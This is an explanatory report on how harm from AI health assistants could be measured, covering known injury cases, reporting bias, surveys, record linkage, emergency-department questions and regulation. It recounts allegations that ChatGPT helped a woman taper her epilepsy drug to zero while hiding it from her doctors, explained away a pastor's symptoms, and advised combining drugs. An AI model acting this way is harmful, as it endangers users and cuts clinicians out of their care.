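Suppose a company grades 3,800 health conversations from each of two groups and finds consequential errors in 76 of each, or 2%. The company can't tell from these grades whether one group is harmed more than the other. If the users behave like those in the invented Groups A and B, about 23 people in Group A will be harmed but only 8 in Group B, because people in Group A act on more errors and have fewer of them caught.

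If a man taking new blood pressure tablets faints on the stairs after an assistant tells him to wait a week, the company that runs the assistant has the conversation but doesn't know he fell. The hospital treats the injury and may report it as a side effect of the tablets, but it has no reason to ask whether he consulted an assistant. To count his fall as harm from an AI error, someone would have to connect it to the conversation and then judge whether he would have waited a week anyway.

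That last judgment is often difficult. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists who reported a case of psychosis in a chatbot user, note that it is unclear how many such cases are new illnesses and how many are existing ones that got worse.

### How the known cases came to light

The original case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes how doctors diagnosed the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. The man, who had studied nutrition at college, came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. A routine blood test showed an unusually high chloride level, because large amounts of bromide register as chloride on the test. The doctors consulted poison control and settled on bromide as the most likely cause. His bromide level was more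 than 200 times the top of the normal range. He told the doctors about using ChatGPT only once treatment had begun to work.

We know about him because he reached a hospital, had a rare poisoning that distorts a common blood test, recovered enough to explain what he had done, and had doctors who wrote up the case. But the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. If an assistant had instead wrongly told him to stop taking a water pill, he might have arrived with heart failure, which hospitals see every day, and nobody would have written a paper about it.

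Lawsuits identify different people. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o explained away the symptoms of Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner when he needed medical care. In July 2025 he nearly died of blood clots in both lungs, and his doctors reportedly thought they were probably caused by his immobility. Winters has two master's degrees, had seen several doctors and had uploaded his medical records to ChatGPT. His family had urged him to get care.

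Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died after taking a combination of drugs, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by the supplement kratom.

The most relevant case for limited language proficiency is that of Bowen Wan, a former Amazon software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese. By 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026), Wan worried that her epilepsy drug was affecting her speech before job interviews, and in January 2026 she asked about cutting the dose from 400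 mg a day to 300 mg. Her parents' lawyers allege that over 25 days ChatGPT drew up a schedule that reduced her dose to zero and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February, aged 31.

Wan's neurologist said afterwards that, with her history, he would not even have considered reducing the dose. He could have caught the error if he had known about the plan. Good access to clinicians protects people less when they hide what they are doing from them, and much less if an assistant helps them hide it.

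The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT's safeguards were weaker in Chinese and that OpenAI did not warn users of this. Xu and colleagues found that most models gave fuller answers in Chinese, but they tested single, low-risk questions, which are a poor guide to how models respond over weeks of messages about stopping a drug. Wan's case is also weak evidence about people with limited English. She had a degree from Arizona State University and had worked as an engineer in the United States, so she may have preferred Chinese.

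No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations.

### Why the known cases involve educated people

All four people had at least some university education. It would be a mistake to conclude that educated people suffer most of the harm, because a case becomes public only after several steps, and education and money help with most of them:

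**Known cases = people harmed × share who reach a clinician or lawyer × share whose AI use comes to light × share whose case someone publishes or takes to court**

A group with twice as many people harmed could produce a tenth as many known cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors harm 1,000 people in a well-served group and 2,000 in a badly served one. In the first group, 80% of those harmed reach a clinician or lawyer, AI use comes to light for 25% of those, and 4% of the resulting cases become public, which makes eight known cases. In the second group, the shares are 40%, 10% and 1%, which makes an average of 0.8 known cases.

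Court cases probably favour well-off people even more than case reports do. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages need a saved chat history, a clear link between the advice and the injury, and losses large enough to pay for years of work. Those losses include lost earnings, which are higher for an engineer than for a cleaner.

The cases are better evidence of how harm happens. According to a *New York Times* analysis that 凤凰网 describes, Wan expressed worry at least 158 times about reducing her medication. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that she consult a professional, but in many conversations it did not. Winters' lawyers allege that ChatGPT's disclaimers became rarer as his conversations got longer. Auditors who ask each question only once would not detect this problem.

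### Asking users what happened

A company could contact a sample of users a week after a health conversation and ask whether they followed the advice, whether they saw anyone about the problem, and how they are now. This would be the cheapest way to estimate what share of errors people act on and what share somebody catches.

The company would also have to contact people who received good answers, because some ill people get worse whatever they read. If 8% of people with a bad answer ended up in hospital within a month, compared with 5% of similar people with a good one, the harm from bad answers would be closer to three percentage points than to eight. Even three could be too high if bad answers are more common for difficult illnesses.

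Follow-up would miss many of the people it most needs to reach. Suppose 5% of a group are harmed, and 40% of the unharmed people reply to a survey. If only 10% of the harmed people reply, because the others are too ill, have died or want nothing more to do with the company, just 1.3% of replies would come from people who were harmed. People who read slowly or have limited English may also ignore a written survey, so the company would need to phone some of them in their own language.

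A company that finds a dangerous answer should warn the user rather than wait a week to see what happens to them, even though the warning may prevent the harm the company was trying to measure. But if the company removes users' identities before grading, to protect their privacy, it may have no way to reach them.

### Linking conversations to medical records

Researchers could compare consenting users' conversations with their later hospital visits, prescriptions and diagnoses. Part of the infrastructure for this already exists. Barnhart and colleagues describe how ChatGPT Health can import a user's medical records through b.well, an American company. The import is meant to give the assistant more information, but researchers could use the same records to see what happened after it gave its advice.

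Record linkage would detect harm that users never connected with an assistant, including slow harm from an untreated illness, and it wouldn't rely on people's memories. But it would be weakest for people with poor access to clinicians, because someone who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses on record. A group whose members go without care can therefore look healthier than one whose members get it.

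Death records would partly solve this problem because they cover nearly everyone, with or without insurance. The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to epilepsy, according to her family's lawyers. That record would look like any other epilepsy death unless it were linked to the weeks of messages about stopping an epilepsy drug.

People who agree to link their records may differ from those who refuse. An undocumented immigrant has good reason to refuse, and someone with low health literacy may not understand a long consent form. A country that holds nearly everyone's records in one system would miss fewer people than the United States, where a patient's records may be spread across several hospitals.

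### Asking at emergency departments and poison centres

Emergency staff could ask patients whether they had consulted an AI assistant about the problem before coming in. U.S. emergency departments have to examine people whether or not they can pay, so asking there would reach many uninsured people whom record linkage would miss.

Researchers need a comparison, because a simple count of patients who say they used an assistant would be almost useless. Many will have used one in a way that had nothing to do with their illness, or will have been correctly told to come in. Researchers could, for example, ask everyone with appendicitis whether they used an assistant, then compare patients whose appendix had burst with those whose had not. Use should be more common among patients with a burst appendix if assistants mostly delay people, and less common if they mostly send people in sooner. The study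 would have to account for access to care, because people without a doctor may be more likely both to ask an assistant and to arrive late.

This approach would miss people who fall ill and then recover or die at home. It would also miss patients who can't answer. The man with bromide poisoning was paranoid when he arrived and probably couldn't have given a useful answer at the front desk, so staff should ask again before discharge. They would also need interpreters for patients with limited English, or those patients would appear to use assistants less than they do.

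Poison centres are well placed to find wrong doses and dangerous substitutions. Anyone can ring one, and hospitals consult them about unusual cases, as the man's doctors did. American centres already pool their cases in a national database, so adding one question would produce national data. But poison centres would rarely hear about a missed cancer or a heart attack mistaken for heartburn.

All of these sources work badly where few people reach a hospital. In countries where many people die without seeing a doctor, researchers sometimes interview relatives about the dead person's symptoms to establish a likely cause of death. They could add a question about AI advice to those interviews, although relatives may not know what the person typed into a phone.

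### Reports like those for drug side effects

Drug regulators accept reports of suspected side effects from patients and clinicians, and require manufacturers to pass on any they receive. A similar system for AI assistants could find rare harms that nobody had thought to test for. For example, a handful of reports about salt substitutes would be enough to prompt an investigation.

Such a system can't measure rates, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. It would be especially misleading for comparing groups, because people who don't recognise a bad answer won't report it, and a form in English will collect few reports from people who can't read English. Pharmacists, community health workers and interpreters could help somewhat by reporting on behalf of patients.

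A report about an assistant also needs more information than a report about a drug, because two people can get different answers to the same question, while packets of the same tablet are nearly identical. Investigators would need the conversation, the model's version and any memories the assistant had stored about the user. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on February 13, 2026, the day before a friend found Wan's body. By the time anyone knew to investigate, outsiders could no longer repeat her questions in the product she had used.

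The AI Incident Database, a public website, accepts reports from anyone and includes the bromide case. But it mostly collects events that journalists or researchers have already described, so harms they overlook are usually missing from it too.

### What American health providers have to do

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In June 2026, the US health department (HHS, 2026) announced that a court had struck down part of the 2024 rule that implements the ban. The ruling concerned gender identity, and HHS said the rule's core protections remained in effect.

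The HHS nondiscrimination rule (published on the US government's GovInfo service) requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical documents, as part of its section on access for people with limited English. Another section covers "patient care decision support tools". These include software and even paper flowcharts for triage, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Providers must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use such tools, as The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections and Advance Health Care* explains.

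These duties apply to the organisation that provides the care. A hospital may be breaking the law if the triage chatbot on its website works badly in Vietnamese. Section 1557 also applies to a clinic's use of a paper flowchart, but it does not apply when a patient asks ChatGPT for the same advice at home, unless OpenAI receives federal money for a health programme that includes ChatGPT.

Even inside a hospital, the law covers only some of the people most at risk. Many people with limited English can rely on the ban on discrimination by national origin, but HHS's list of protected characteristics doesn't include low health literacy, low income or the lack of a regular doctor. The rule also doesn't require providers to count injuries or publish error rates by group.

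### Medical-device law and AI law

Medical-device rules require manufacturers to look for harm. In the United States, a company that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But software counts as a device only if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, and regulators judge this largely from what the maker says about it. OpenAI responded to the Winters lawsuit by saying that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice in first case*. The FDA does not appear to have treated any general-purpose assistant as a medical device.

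Whether medical-device law in the European Union and the UK covers a product also depends on the purpose its maker intends. The UK's Yellow Card scheme lets patients report problems with medical devices, including software. But if a chatbot isn't legally a device, device law doesn't require its maker to investigate, and the UK has no general AI law that would.

The EU's reporting duty comes closest to requiring companies to look for harm from home use. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The duty applies whether or not the assistant is a medical device. But developers can report only what they find out, and the Act doesn't require them to follow up with users or compare harm by language or literacy. Its stricter duties for AI in medical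 devices won't apply until August 2027 at the earliest, and wouldn't cover a chatbot that falls outside device law.

Two Californian laws regulate how AI is presented in healthcare, but neither requires anyone to measure harm. One bans AI systems from using terms that imply a healthcare licence, and the lawyers for both Winters and Nelson's parents invoke it. The other requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to say so and to explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

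As of December 2026, providers have duties to look for harm because they treat patients, and device makers do because of what they claim their products do. Outside the EU's rule on serious incidents, little requires the company behind a general assistant to find out whether its health advice hurts people at home.

### Making developers report

Developers have the conversation records, the old models and the means to contact users, so a reporting duty would be relatively easy for them to meet. They could publish rates of consequential errors and follow-up results for each main group, and report serious injuries within a fixed time.

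But companies have little reason to look hard for harm. A company that surveys its users thoroughly will report more injuries than one that doesn't, and may look more dangerous even if its assistant is safer. Its findings may also help people who sue it. Nelson's parents argue that the advice he got "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. That argument would have been harder to make against a company with no metrics.

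Regulators could reduce this problem by making every large developer use the same follow-up questions and sampling method. They could also stop plaintiffs from using a company's safety analyses in court, as American law already does for some hospital reports about medical errors. This protection should not cover the conversations themselves, because injured people need them to show what happened to them.

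### Giving auditors access

Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers give researchers a reliable way to test the product that consumers actually use. Outsiders can't currently recreate the effects of stored memories, linked medical records or a long chat history at scale. Pu and colleagues cite the Winters lawsuit, in which ChatGPT allegedly tailored its health advice to the user's religion. Without such access, they argue, society leaves the assessment of consumer health AI to the companies that sell it.

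This proposal deals well with the incentive problem. It also raises few privacy concerns, because auditors can invent the users. For example, they could test the assistant with a simulated patient who writes in Chinese for several weeks and gradually lowers the dose of a medicine. But simulated patients can't come to harm, so this access would improve estimates of error rates without revealing harm rates.

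To measure harm, auditors would need real conversations and some knowledge of what happened afterwards. That makes privacy a much bigger problem. Auditors could use conversations only from people who had agreed, and work inside a secure system that lets them take out only group totals. Such an audit would be expensive, and Noora Health could not afford the same one as OpenAI, so the duty should probably apply only above a certain number of users.

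Barnhart and colleagues want audits of safety and equity that concentrate on triage. They also argue that evaluations should be based on whether unmet needs have fallen and access has improved, rather than on how much people use the product. That would help measure the net effect as well as the errors.

The lawyers for Winters and for Nelson's parents want courts to pause OpenAI's consumer health products. Winters' lawyers want the pause to last until independent auditors find the products safe, and they also want ChatGPT to refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment. Refusing would prevent many errors, but it would also withhold good advice, and people without a doctor would lose the most. A court hearing one injured person's case is poorly placed to weigh those people's interests.

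### Having public agencies look

Public agencies could run the surveys at emergency departments and poison centres. They would not need any company's cooperation, and they could detect harm from small models that people run on their own computers. Developers have no record of those conversations. The agencies could also make sure that community clinics and interpreters took part.

Americans make roughly 150 million emergency visits a year, so asking a 15-second question at every visit would take about 625,000 hours of staff time. Asking at a few dozen hospitals for a few weeks a year would take far less, and the sample could deliberately include places where many patients have limited English or no insurance. Patients might fear that their answer could affect their care or reach an insurer, so staff should keep it out of the ordinary medical record unless it matters for treatment.

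The agencies would still need help from developers, because a patient's memory of a chatbot's advice is less reliable than a record of it. A modest first step would be to require developers to keep health conversations and the exact model version for a year, unless the user deletes them. Developers would also have to release both quickly at the request of a patient or a deceased patient's family. Doctors who suspected that an assistant had contributed to an injury could then help patients request the record, including patients who would never think of hiring a lawyer.
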